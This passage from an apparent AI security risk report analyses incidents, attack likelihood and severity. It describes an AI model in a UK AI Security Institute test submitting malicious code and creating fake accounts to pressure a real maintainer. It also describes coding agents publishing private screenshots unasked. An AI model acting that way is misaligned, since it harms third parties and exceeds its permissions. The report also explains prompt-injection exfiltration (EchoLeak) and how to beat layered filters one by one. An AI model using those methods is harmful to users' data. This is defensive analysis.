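Microsoft designed Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, to sound like a good-natured young American woman. The company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, published on Friday 25 March 2016, dates the launch to Wednesday 23 March. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks within hours and went on to generate its own.

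Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours of launch, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports. By then the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That averages more than one a second, so staff could hardly have checked each tweet before it appeared.

The first four points on the timeline therefore fall within about a day. Microsoft introduced the weakness to the public at launch, and users seem to have found and used it before the company knew about it. Microsoft detected the harm and acted within 24 hours, though these accounts do not give the hour of detection.

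Taking Tay offline stopped the harm but did not fix the weakness, so the case has no repair date. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that the company would look to bring Tay back only when it was more confident of anticipating malicious intent. An assessor should record the shutdown as containment and leave the repair date blank. Otherwise Microsoft would appear to have repaired the weakness in a day and would seem much better prepared than it was.

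The "hours" in this case are counted from Tay's launch, but the trigger was the first hostile message, which came later. If that message arrived three hours after the launch and Tay repeated it at once, the onset was a few seconds. The press accounts are not detailed enough to settle this, so the entry should be "hours at most".

They are also not detailed enough to show what kind of attack it was. When Tay repeated a remark because a user had just typed it, the attack worked through a single input. If Tay later generated similar remarks because it had learned from earlier conversations, that was poisoning. The repairs would differ, since a developer can switch off a repeating function in minutes but may have to retrain a poisoned model.

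Microsoft blamed Tay's misbehavior on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. The company had an obvious interest in describing it that way, and Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph, quoted by Wikipedia, saw Tay as an example of artificial intelligence "at its very worst". Both views are compatible with classifying the case as an attack. Users chose inputs to make Tay misbehave, which is an attack whether or not they coordinated, and Microsoft had released a system that let them succeed. Tay is probably as close as any real case comes to the usual description of attacks as fast and external.

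### EchoLeak: repaired before any known use

EchoLeak, the forerunner of the three ReLeak routes, was an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, which found it, called it the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison's (2025) *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* instead describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

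In a familiar attack on AI assistants, hostile text makes the assistant collect private data and put it in the address of a link. The data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks the link. EchoLeak needed no click. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes Copilot sending the data out automatically. The particular flaw may have been new, but any vendor of such an assistant already had good reason to expect something like it.

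The dates are fairly well known from the discovery onwards. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The first two dates are known only to the month, so the repair came between 90 and 150 days after the report. Aim Labs published 11 to 41 days after the repair.

The date when the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711 was introduced is unknown. For ordinary software, an entry in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software weaknesses, often names the affected versions, and an investigator can look up when the earliest one came out. The copy of this flaw's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* has only a dash in the version field. Microsoft runs and changes Copilot on its own servers, so customers have no version number to look up.

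Running the service centrally also has an advantage. Microsoft protected its customers by changing its own servers, so the date of the patch is close to the date the repair was in place. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. However, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw and users did not need to do anything.

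The reliability of the first half of that statement depends on Microsoft's records. The company can search its own logs for signs of the attack, so it is much better placed than any customer to find them. But the logs may not go back to the day the weakness appeared, and outsiders cannot repeat the search. "None known" is a fair entry for use, and it has stronger support here than in a case where nobody could look.

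Customers were exposed to a serious weakness for at least three months after Microsoft learned of it, and they had no way of knowing. Keeping quiet probably protected them, because publishing the flaw would also have alerted attackers. But it meant that a company with very sensitive files could not choose to keep the assistant off until May. If somebody had used the flaw, the harm would have begun when the victim next asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the hostile email.

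The time to repair also depends on what the coder counts as the weakness. In May 2025, Microsoft closed the particular route by which data left, and it closed the three ReLeak routes in the same product 16 to 18 months later. If the weakness is instead the assistant's inability to tell its user's wishes from a stranger's text, it still has not been repaired. This broader definition is better for assessing whether the product is safe, and the narrower one for judging how quickly Microsoft responds to reports.

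EchoLeak belongs in the category on either definition, even if nobody ever used it.

### The MCP kit: one flaw and many repairs

Many agents connect to outside tools through a shared standard called MCP, and developers often start with its official Python software kit. A flaw in this kit let a malicious tool server steal an application's login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026).

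Applications usually access other services through OAuth, a login standard that gives the application a token to use instead of a user's password. To get the token, the application must know which login service to contact, and under MCP it gets this information from the tool server. Affected versions of the kit did not always verify it, so a malicious server could direct the application to a login service the attacker controlled. The application would send its credentials there, and the attacker could use them to request a valid token from the real service, with the application's permissions.

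The flaw counts as an AI security risk because AI systems depend on the kit, even though the flaw doesn't involve fooling a language model.

The weakness existed in the kit for at least 430 days, or about 14 months, before the maintainers released the repaired versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, on 7 September 2026. The oldest affected version is 1.9.1. Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 53365* (2025), a 4 July 2025 entry for an unrelated flaw, lists version 1.10.0 as that flaw's repair, so version 1.9.1 must have been released by then.

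A post by the security researcher Billieres, online by 13 March 2026, describes what appears to be the same weakness in both the Python kit and its sister kit for TypeScript, another programming language. Billieres had reported it to Anthropic, which created MCP, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an issue it was already tracking. If it is the same weakness, at least 178 days passed between its discovery and its repair, and the description was public throughout. EchoLeak's details, by contrast, became public only after the repair.

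Cycode, the security company credited with reporting the flaw, carried out the full theft in a test. It is unknown whether anyone has done this to a real product, and it would be hard to find out because a user who has to approve the login sees the genuine login page. Two of the kit's login modes need no one's approval, and they received a higher severity score (7.5, versus 6.5 for the mode that needs approval). The onset would probably last seconds from the moment of connection in those two modes, while in the other it would last until the user approved the login.

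The last point on the timeline is the hardest to fill in, because after a supplier releases a repair, the developers of each product must still install it. According to The Hacker News, installing the new version changes nothing for the two modes that work without a person until the developers also name the login service to which the credentials belong. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that kind of warning by default. Developers should also clear old registrations stored by the application, and replace the credentials if the application may have connected to an untrusted server. One of the stolen items is a long-lived secret that works until someone changes it, so a thief could still get in after all the software is up to date.

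If a firm installed version 1.30.0 on 8 September and did nothing more, its records would show the flaw as repaired, but its product might be as exposed as before. Its customers could not tell. It is better to record separate repair dates for the kit, each product and the credentials, even though most of the later dates will be blank.

Companies that rely on public databases may have heard about the flaw late. On 29 September, 22 days after the repair, the flaw still had no CVE number, the identifier many automated checks use to match software with known flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists seven other flaws in the same kit from 2025 and 2026 but not this one.

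The flaw exposes an application built with the kit only if the application connects to tool servers over the web, uses one of the affected login modes, and can reach a server that the application's owner doesn't fully control. It doesn't affect programs that connect only to tools on the same computer, or the tool servers themselves. Counting every product that uses the kit would therefore exaggerate the problem, and nobody has published a count of those that meet all three conditions.

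On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of the TypeScript kit published five security notices, including one about a server that could send one client's answers to another. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *MCP-SDK* that installing the new version is not enough to fix three of the five, because developers also have to change their own code or settings.

### Screenshots that agents published themselves

In September 2026 the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at 343 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Coding agents had put them there (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*).

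The cases that Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to change something on a screen and attach pictures from before and after, so that colleagues could review the change. A person can add a picture by dragging it into the browser, but GitHub's command-line program, which agents use, could not attach one. So the agents created a new public repository (a project folder that anyone can open), put the pictures there and linked to them from the private review.

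Glow's *PixelLeak* describes a reproduction of this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a private version of Minesweeper. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub would not show reviewers an image from a private repository and concluded that the images had to go elsewhere. It carefully worked out how reviewers would see the images, but not who else could see them.

Some of the exposed material was sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included billing records for a utility company. At a financial firm, they showed an internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. At about a third of the organisations, developers used the same small open-source tool, which publishes screenshots for code reviews.

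The best-dated case is at a software vendor where agents began publishing screenshots in early July 2026. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a set of instructions to reuse on later tasks. They eventually uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features still weeks or months from release. Glow began contacting affected organisations on 9 September and published its findings on 29 September. If the vendor learned of the problem from Glow, it did so about two months after the first exposure.

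The onset was much shorter, because an image became public as soon as the agent uploaded it, probably within minutes of the developer's request. Detection took so long partly because 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team would not normally look. Automated scanners were little help, since they search for passwords in text and don't read images.

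This case also needs repairs in several places. Companies need to find and remove the images, including those in the accounts of people who have left. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article, says that GitHub's command-line program now has an option for attaching images, though this is worth confirming with GitHub. The article adds that the new option does not change the skills agents have already saved, so an agent may keep using the old method when it is no longer needed.

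There is no sign that an attacker caused the exposure; a request from the company's own developer triggered it. But the evidence does not establish the claim by Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, that nothing was stolen, because anyone could have copied a public image without the company noticing. The trade press reports, such as Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, rely on Glow's findings, so they do not independently confirm the figures. Glow also sells security products for AI agents.

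Although the exposure happened fast and resembles a breach, it does not belong under AI security risk because nobody exploited a weakness. In the MIT scheme it would most naturally go under privacy, with the codes AI, unintentional and post-deployment. If a stranger later used one of the images to break into a company, that would be an attack on the company. Calling it an attack on an AI system would stretch the definition, since the agent produced the images and does not depend on them.

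The agents' ability to publish without asking, however, gives an attacker a way to send data out, which is one of Willison's three conditions for a leak. An attacker who got instructions into such an agent could make it publish files by the same route it used for the screenshots. An assessor should therefore keep the September event out of the category but record the permission behind it as a vulnerability. Requiring a person's approval before an agent creates anything public would deal with both.

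### A test in which the model was the attacker

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted.

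When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

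Most of the timeline is blank. The attempt took place in July, and the two accounts of it followed in October. The institute found no harm, so there is no onset of harm to measure, and the event counts as an incident only because it was a near miss.

Whether the trigger was external depends on whose system is being assessed. The attack came from outside the software project, but for the institute it came from a test its own staff had set up, and no outsider had manipulated the model. Because the AI system was the attacker and the project was the target, on the public facts this case does not belong in the category and is better treated as a failure of the model's behaviour and of the limits around the test.

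That could have changed if the maintainer had accepted the code. If an AI product had then installed the project's software and been compromised through it, the product would have suffered a supply-chain attack, which would belong in the category even though a model had written the code.

### The cases side by side

Tay and the screenshots are the only cases in which harm is known to have followed a trigger, and it followed quickly in both. Only one involved attackers, so rapid harm is poor evidence of an attack, though it is still a good reason to act quickly whatever the cause.

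For EchoLeak and the MCP flaw, the onsets in the table are inferred from how an attack would work, but the long intervals are better documented. Defenders had months to act and used most of them. A company that prepared only for the moment of attack would have missed the period when a repair could have prevented the attack.

Five chosen cases cannot show what is typical. Three of them are public in detail because researchers found a problem and published the dates, which a successful attacker has no reason to do. Weaknesses that attackers found first and used quietly are probably missing, and they could have lain dormant for much less time than these cases suggest.

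| Case | Trigger | Onset | Dormancy | Does it belong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Hostile messages from Twitter users; external | Hours at most | Hours at most from launch | Yes |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Arrival of a hostile email; external | Until Copilot next retrieves the email (inferred) | Start unknown; no known use before the repair in May 2025 | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| MCP Python kit, 2026 | Contact with a malicious tool server; external | Seconds, or until a person approves the login (inferred) | At least 14 months until the kit's repair, if nobody used it | Yes, as a vulnerability in something AI systems depend on |
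| Published screenshots, 2026 | A developer's request; internal | Probably minutes | Start unknown; no known attacker | No, but the agents' power to publish unasked is a vulnerability |
| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | The institute's own test; external only from the project's side | None, as no harm resulted | Unknown | No; the AI system was the attacker and not the target |

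## Estimating how likely and how severe an attack is

A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its email assistant needs some idea of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Test results, incident counts, records of exploited software flaws and expert surveys can all help, but none directly measures the chance that this particular assistant will leak files next year.

### Why past frequency misleads

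Counting past failures works fairly well for accidents. If an assistant has run for 1,000 days without sending the payroll to the wrong person by mistake, the chance of such a mistake on any one day is probably below 0.3%. This follows from a statistical rule of thumb that, after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. The rule assumes that future days will be much like the last 1,000, which is often reasonable for accidents.

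Past incident rates are a poor guide to future attacks because an attacker chooses the time and the target. If an AI assistant goes a thousand days without a known incident, it may be resistant to attacks, but it may also be that nobody tried, or that somebody succeeded and nobody noticed. Attempts can go from none to hundreds in a week if someone publishes a working method, or if the company operating the assistant lets it make payments. The earlier record would contain no sign of either change.

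An average success rate can mislead because attackers can look for the weakest system. Suppose a company runs 20 assistants, and attacks succeed 0.5% of the time against 19 of them and 20% of the time against the other. The average success rate is about 1.5%, so an attacker who sent ten messages, each to an assistant picked at random, would have a 14% chance of at least one success. If the attacker found the weak assistant and sent it all ten messages, the chance would be 89%.

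It makes more sense to estimate the number of attempts and their success rate separately. The number of attempts depends mostly on what an attacker could gain and what each attempt costs. A hostile email costs almost nothing to send, so the owner of an assistant with access to valuable files should expect many of them. Test results are the best evidence of the success rate, but they are easy to misread when an attacker can try more than once.

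### How repeated attempts change the odds

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are also independent, so that knowing the result of one does not help to predict the next, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

By this formula, even a 1% success rate per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

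According to Help Net Security, the International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about a 6.7% chance of success, because 1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5. An attacker with 100 attempts would then succeed at least once about 99.9% of the time.

But attackers would also succeed against 50% of targets within ten attempts if attacks always worked on half of the targets and never worked on the rest. In that case, another 90 attempts wouldn't raise the figure. Help Net Security's account is consistent with this possibility, since it also describes attackers getting through about half of protections when they can try repeatedly. The table shows both possibilities and one in between.

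| What lies behind the 50% | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target gives way to 6.7% of attempts | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 60% of targets give way to 16.4% of attempts, and the rest never do | 9.8% | 50% | 60% |
| Half the targets always give way, and the rest never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real results can differ greatly from the first row. In the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat compared, attacks on an agent using a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and reached practically 100% long before the 200th. Some of the attacks or tasks were evidently much harder than others. Still, making 200 attempts more than quadrupled the attackers' chances, so the single-attempt figure would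 also have been a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

An assessor can tell these situations apart by asking for the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the same target, and the result affects what the company should do. If each attempt has a 6.7% chance of success on every target, limiting an attacker to three attempts reduces the chance of a successful attack to 19%. If attacks always succeed on half the targets, the limit doesn't help, and the company has to find and fix those targets.

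The formula can also underestimate the chance of a successful attack. If p comes from a fixed list of old attacks, no choice of k will make up for the much higher success rates that Nasr and colleagues found when attackers adapted to a defence. And k has to include attempts by everyone who might try. If a company limits each account to three attempts, fifty people can still make 150 between them.

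Test results are also uncertain because a model may answer the same input differently on different tries. For this reason, *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, argues that testers should combine many runs under the same conditions. Even if all 200 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of thumb for accidents. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

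### Incident counts and exploited flaws

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's entries by the Repository's categories. It attributes 426 incidents, or 35%, to malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200. Among incidents reported in 2025, the share was 57%.

Of the 426 incidents, 329 (77%) are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, in which criminals use AI against people rather than attack AI systems. Across the whole database, the AI systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos. Attacks on AI systems belong to a different domain, under subdomain 2.2, and the tracker's written summary gives no count for that subdomain. The total for malicious actors therefore doesn't measure AI security risk, and its rise is not evidence of a surge in attacks on AI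 systems.

The database also depends on what people notice and report. Victims may never discover a leak, and a company that does may keep quiet about it. The timeline published by the MIT AI Risk Repository shows no more than three incidents a year under socioeconomic and environmental harm, too few to be a realistic measure of AI's effects on work and the environment. A deepfake fraud is much easier to date and describe than a gradual change or a theft that goes unnoticed.

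Incident counts don't account for how many AI assistants are in use. If incidents double while the number of assistants triples, the rate per assistant falls by a third. Counts also don't measure severity, so a leak of one file adds as much to the total as a leak of a million. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, notes that neither the AI Incident Database nor AVID has a structured system for scoring severity.

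Records of ordinary software flaws are far larger. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new entries by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400. That share has stayed level while the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too.

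It is tempting to apply the 1.4% to AI. The security company Trend Micro counted 2,130 AI-related flaws published in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before, according to Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 30 of them. There are several reasons to distrust that number:

- Lists of flaws mostly contain separate defects that a vendor can repair. An assistant's tendency to obey text from strangers is a weakness of almost every such product, and it has no entry of its own.
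- The 1.4% is a share of flaws and not of victims. One flaw in an assistant that millions of people use may matter more than a thousand flaws in obscure programs.
- Exploiting an ordinary flaw often takes technical skill, while anybody can write an email to an assistant.
- A flaw counts as exploited only if someone detects it, and a leak that looks like normal use of an assistant is hard to detect.

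The first three reasons suggest that 1.4% is too low for prompt injection in a widely used product. For a flaw in a rarely used AI library, 1.4% could just as easily be too high.

Girnus and colleagues also report that nearly half of the AI flaws with a severity score are rated high or critical. Those ratings mainly describe what an attacker could do with a flaw and how hard the flaw would be to exploit. They do not measure how many attackers are trying, so assessors should not treat a critical rating as a high probability of attack.

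### What 272 experts expect

Where records are this thin, researchers can ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about the 24 risks in the MIT Repository. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 reported expertise in AI security.

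For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk could cause in the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, which MIT FutureTech lists in full. Financial and privacy harms are the most relevant to a leak.

| Level | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
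| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society |
| Catastrophic | Over $100 billion | A total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy |

A loss of $50 billion does not fit any level of this scale. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for "catastrophic" after a pilot test, which left a gap below it, and they accepted the gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

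The experts made estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. On average, they rated dangerous capabilities, competition among developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the most severe.

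AI security is not one of the five risks whose chance of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, so it ranks sixth at best. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, which puts its chance between 5% and 10%. The range is wider under business as usual, where the figure for AI security was probably no higher than about 18%, because the four largest reductions from mitigation, of 8 to 10 percentage points, were for other risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's interactive chart, *AI Priority Risk View*, shows the values for each risk in both scenarios.

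Even 5% is a startlingly high probability for harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn, with good reason, that the values summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the areas in which they may have been most worried. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a 10% estimate could correspond to 1%.

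Two factors may have raised the survey's figure for security in particular. Respondents had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most severe of them. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people may picture severe security failures more easily than severe gradual changes.

The formula for repeated attempts should not be used to combine these values. It would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 for eighteen independent risks at 10% each. Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe from their results, since they did not ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

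The survey's written comments are more useful to an ordinary company than its percentages for catastrophic outcomes. One expert on AI security expected "substantial" incidents, meaning losses of $1 million to $100 million or of data on up to a million people, to be frequent under business as usual, because companies are adding agents, connectors and suppliers faster than they can secure them. The expert thought good practice would make the worst outcomes less likely, but that substantial incidents would stay common as more companies adopt AI. This is one person's judgement, but it concerns events most companies can prepare for.

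Another expert objected to the panel's view that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. This expert argued that users often suffer the harm, but developers and the companies running the systems are the ones exposed to attack. A company can therefore estimate the likelihood of an attack from its own exposure, but its estimate of severity has to include its clients' losses, which may be much larger than its own.

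### Severity as permissions, data and reach

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the system is allowed to do, what data it can access, and how many people or other systems the attack can reach. These factors multiply, so if any of them is zero, there is no harm of that kind, however easily the attack succeeds.

Suppose a firm has 5,000 workers, each with an email assistant that can open the records of 400 clients. The table uses the survey's privacy levels to rate a leak under four arrangements.

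| Arrangement | Largest possible leak | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read records but has no way to send data out | 0 clients | Negligible |
| It can send email, and the attack reaches one worker | 400 clients | Minor |
| It can send email, and the attack reaches all 5,000 workers | 400 × 5,000 = 2 million clients | Severe |
| As above, but each assistant can open only 20 records without approval | 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 clients | Substantial |

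Testing the model alone would produce the same attack success rate in all four cases, although an attack could leak anything from no data to the data of two million people.

The product is an upper limit, and the true number would be lower if many workers deal with the same clients, because their assistants would leak the same records repeatedly. If all the assistants can search one central database, one compromised assistant may be enough to leak everything, so the data available to each one matters far more than the number of workers reached. Reach can also extend beyond the firm when an assistant forwards the hostile message to outside contacts, or when other companies rely on the same model and suffer losses at the same time.

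A firm also needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm. Removing an assistant's ability to send data out eliminates the leak, but a stranger could still put a false payment request in a summary. The severity of that harm depends on what the summary's reader is permitted to do. If the reader can approve a transfer of $500,000, the possible loss is $500,000, even though the assistant has no access to money.

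Some scoring systems add the factors instead of multiplying them. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* from PointGuard AI, a company that sells AI security products, combines five scores from 0 to 10. The importance of the affected assets and data counts for 25% of the total, how easily the problem spreads for 20%, and how readily attackers can exploit it for 15%. With these weights, an issue that scored 0 for the importance of the assets and 10 on everything else would still get 7.5 out of 10. The index also gives more weight to observed harm than to hypothetical worst cases. That suits a ranking of past incidents, but it would give a low score to a serious vulnerability like EchoLeak, which nobody is known to have exploited.

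### When a fooled model does not defeat the system

One of the experts in the survey argued that the vulnerability lies in the AI system and not in the model. That goes too far, since models do obey strangers' text, but it is right about where harm is decided. For the email assistant to leak files, the message must get past the spam filter, the assistant must read it, the model must follow the instructions, and the block on outgoing data must fail. Suppose the chances of these are 50%, 80%, 5% and 10%. The chance that one message causes a leak is then:

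0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%

After 100 independent messages, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. An assessor who considered only the model's 5% would calculate a 99% chance and might cancel a project that needed only modest improvements.

The calculation can also underestimate the risk. The outgoing block's 10% failure rate may hold only for ordinary traffic, while an attacker who knows a way round the block will get through every time. The chance of a leak then rises to 2% per message, or 87% over 100 messages. The traffic block in the ReLeak case failed in this way, so an assessor should accept a low failure rate only if someone has tested the block by trying to beat it.

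Layered defences are weaker than they look if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of hostile messages. If they fail independently, one message in 1,000 gets past all three. But an attacker who can see which filter stopped a message can keep changing one part of it until it passes the first filter, then work on the second and third. At an average of ten attempts per filter, this takes about 30 attempts instead of 1,000. Help Net Security reports that layered protections have failed in tests where attackers targeted each filter in sequence. Hiding which filter stopped a message makes this kind of attack harder.

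Because so many of the inputs are guesses, a range is more honest than a single number. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace, called probabilistic risk assessment, in which assessors trace the paths to harm and estimate bands of likelihood and severity. A simple version for the email assistant might look like this:

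| Estimate | Hostile messages a year | Chance that one causes a leak | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| High | 1,000 | 2% | Almost 100% |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of about 200. More arithmetic won't narrow that range, but having a skilled attacker test the whole system might, because it would replace the guess in the third column with a measurement. The number of hostile messages will stay uncertain because it depends on people the company doesn't know.

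The company can estimate severity much better than likelihood. In an afternoon, it can look up which files the assistant can open, where the assistant can send them and how many workers use it. If the firm in the earlier example caps each assistant at 20 records, the largest possible leak falls from 2 million clients to 100,000, whether the chance of an attack is 0.5% or close to 100%.

Multiplying likelihood by loss gives an expected loss, which is useful for comparing the cost of a defence with its benefit. But very different risks can have the same expected loss. A 20% annual chance of losing $1 million and a 0.02% annual chance of losing $1 billion both come to $200,000 a year. A large company can absorb the smaller loss, while the larger one could end the business, so it makes sense to set limits on both the largest loss and the average loss.

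## Separating attacks from slow systemic and structural risks

Some harm from AI has no attacker and no clear starting point. If many firms each replace a few more staff with AI every year, a lot of people may lose work even though nobody exploited a weakness and every system worked as intended. Researchers usually call such risks systemic or structural. A *systemic risk* is a risk of broad harm to society from the widespread use of AI. A *structural risk* is a risk of harm from incentives and relations among many actors, with no single actor at fault. The two overlap heavily, and job loss is an example of both.

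Slow systemic and structural risks can be as serious as any attack, but they need different remedies. For example, a tax on AI profits might help address unemployment, while stopping an attack sent by email is work for a security team.

### Harm with no single culprit

In the 2010s it was common to divide AI risk into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention only to the last step in a chain of causes. One of their examples is the First World War. On one prominent but disputed account, the interlocking schedules of Europe's railways helped cause the war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

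Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person or organisation had behaved differently. If the risk would have been much lower, misuse or accident is a good description, but if it would have been about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Suppose 100 equally large employers in a city each use AI to cut 2% of their jobs a year. After ten years, 18.3% of the jobs are gone. If one employer refuses to cut any, 18.1% are still gone, and that employer may lose business to the other 99. By contrast, the leak in the email example would not have happened if the stranger had sent nothing or the company had blocked the assistant from sending data out.

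Real events are often harder to classify. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. The crash was an accident, but a more careful engineer in the same job would have faced the same pressure.

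Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three kinds:

- Existing pressures make AI more dangerous, as when a company releases an untested model because a competitor is about to release one.
- AI changes society, as many people believe social media algorithms have done by pushing users towards more extreme content.
- Each makes the other worse in a feedback loop, as when distrust between rival countries leads both to automate their weapons.

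Kilian contrasts all three with "a finite accident or attack", but also argues that most AI risks have structural causes. That is probably true, and it makes "structural" a poor category for sorting cases. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, discusses limiting the category to risks where structural causes are especially important, but acknowledges that its boundaries would then be vague. Asking about structural causes in every case, including attacks, is more useful than making an assessor choose between "structural" and "attack".

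The label also affects who gets blamed. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. If a company gave a poorly protected assistant access to its clients' files and the files leaked, it would have an interest in calling the leak structural.

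### How slow harm could build up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how job loss could become a much larger problem. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People earn money by working, and firms produce what they want to buy. If AI does most of the work, by default less of the money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

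Something similar could happen to governments. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state living on taxes from AI companies could do the same. No AI system has to plot against anyone for this to happen. Firms that insist on close human oversight may be slower than their competitors and lose to them.

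In the milder version of this future, people stay fairly rich but lose influence over what the economy produces. This loss would be easy to miss because growth figures could stay high throughout. In the severe version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

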